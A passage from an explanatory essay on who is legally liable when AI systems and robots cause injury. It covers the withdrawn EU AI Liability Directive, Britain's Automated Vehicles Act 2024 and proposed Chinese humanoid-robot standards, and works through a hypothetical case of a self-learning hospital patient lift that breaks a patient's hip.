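The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with that proof by letting courts presume, in some cases, a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did or failed to do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

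The AI Act cannot fill this gap by itself, because it mainly regulates how companies make and use AI and gives no general right to compensation. Still, the withdrawal matters less for a patient injured by a clearly defective lift than for one injured mainly because of how a hospital used it.

### Naming a responsible company in advance

Britain decides who is responsible for a self-driving car before an accident happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving vehicle must have a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it has to provide, a rule relevant to conduct like Cruise's after the San Francisco crash.

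The person in charge of such a car generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives itself. This protection can end if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. It would not have covered Vasquez, because she was supervising a test car that still needed a safety driver. If a self-driving car injures somebody, its insurer generally has to pay first under an earlier law from 2018, and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove that the car was defective.

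In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. A similar law for hospitals could protect a nurse from blame for a lift's movements unless the nurse had ignored a clear request for help that left enough time to respond. The law would have to define "enough time" realistically, since a nurse may be busy with another patient.

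China is planning rules to make responsibility easier to trace. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ethics standard would cover robots in home care, elderly care and childcare. It would give each robot a tamper-proof identifier and set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

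An identifier can show which company made a robot and who operated it. To find out whose decision caused an injury, investigators would also need records of the robot's behaviour, and another of the nine planned standards concerns data recording. The ethics standard is not yet in force and would not by itself settle who must pay.

Under separate research guidelines from China's science ministry, developers must ensure that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation when necessary, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). When a robot is holding a patient in mid-air, being able to adjust its operation could matter more than being able to terminate it.

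### Who would pay for a patient's broken hip

Suppose that in 2027 an EU hospital buys a new patient lift from a manufacturer in Japan. An EU company imports it, and a French firm supplies its learning software. Over eight months the lift adapts to the ward, and one night it lowers a patient so fast that she breaks her hip. Nobody foresaw the change in its behaviour. Her losses come to €200,000.

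| Party | Position under the product directive |
|---|---|
| Japanese manufacturer | Liable if the lift was defective |
| EU importer | Liable alongside the manufacturer |
| French software firm | Liable if its software was defective and made the lift defective |
| Hospital | Not liable, unless it had substantially modified the lift itself |
| Nurse | Not liable |
| The lift | Cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person |

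The patient would have a strong case. She could argue that a lift that breaks someone's hip during an ordinary transfer has obviously malfunctioned, so the court should presume a defect. As long as the manufacturer controlled the software, it could not defend itself by showing that the lift had learned to move too fast only after the sale. It would also struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the need for a fixed speed limit.

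If several companies are liable, the directive lets the patient claim the full €200,000 from any one of them, which can then try to recover a share from the others. A mistake by the nurse would not reduce what the companies owe the patient, although the patient's own fault might. Grabbing the bed rail in fright should not count heavily against her, since designers should expect patients to do that. She could also sue the hospital for negligence under national law if, for example, it had ignored earlier complaints about the lift's speed.

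If the lift had instead moved gently and her hip had broken because of an undiagnosed bone disease, a court might find that the lift was as safe as people could reasonably expect. She would then receive nothing under the directive, though health insurance or another public scheme might cover some of her costs.

Even if she wins, the payment will not establish whether anyone wronged her. The court has to judge whether the lift was safe, but it need not decide whether its makers behaved well. The manufacturer might also settle early, before it has to disclose why the lift sped up. She could still reasonably ask who decided that the lift should keep learning while moving patients, and whether that person can justify the decision to her.
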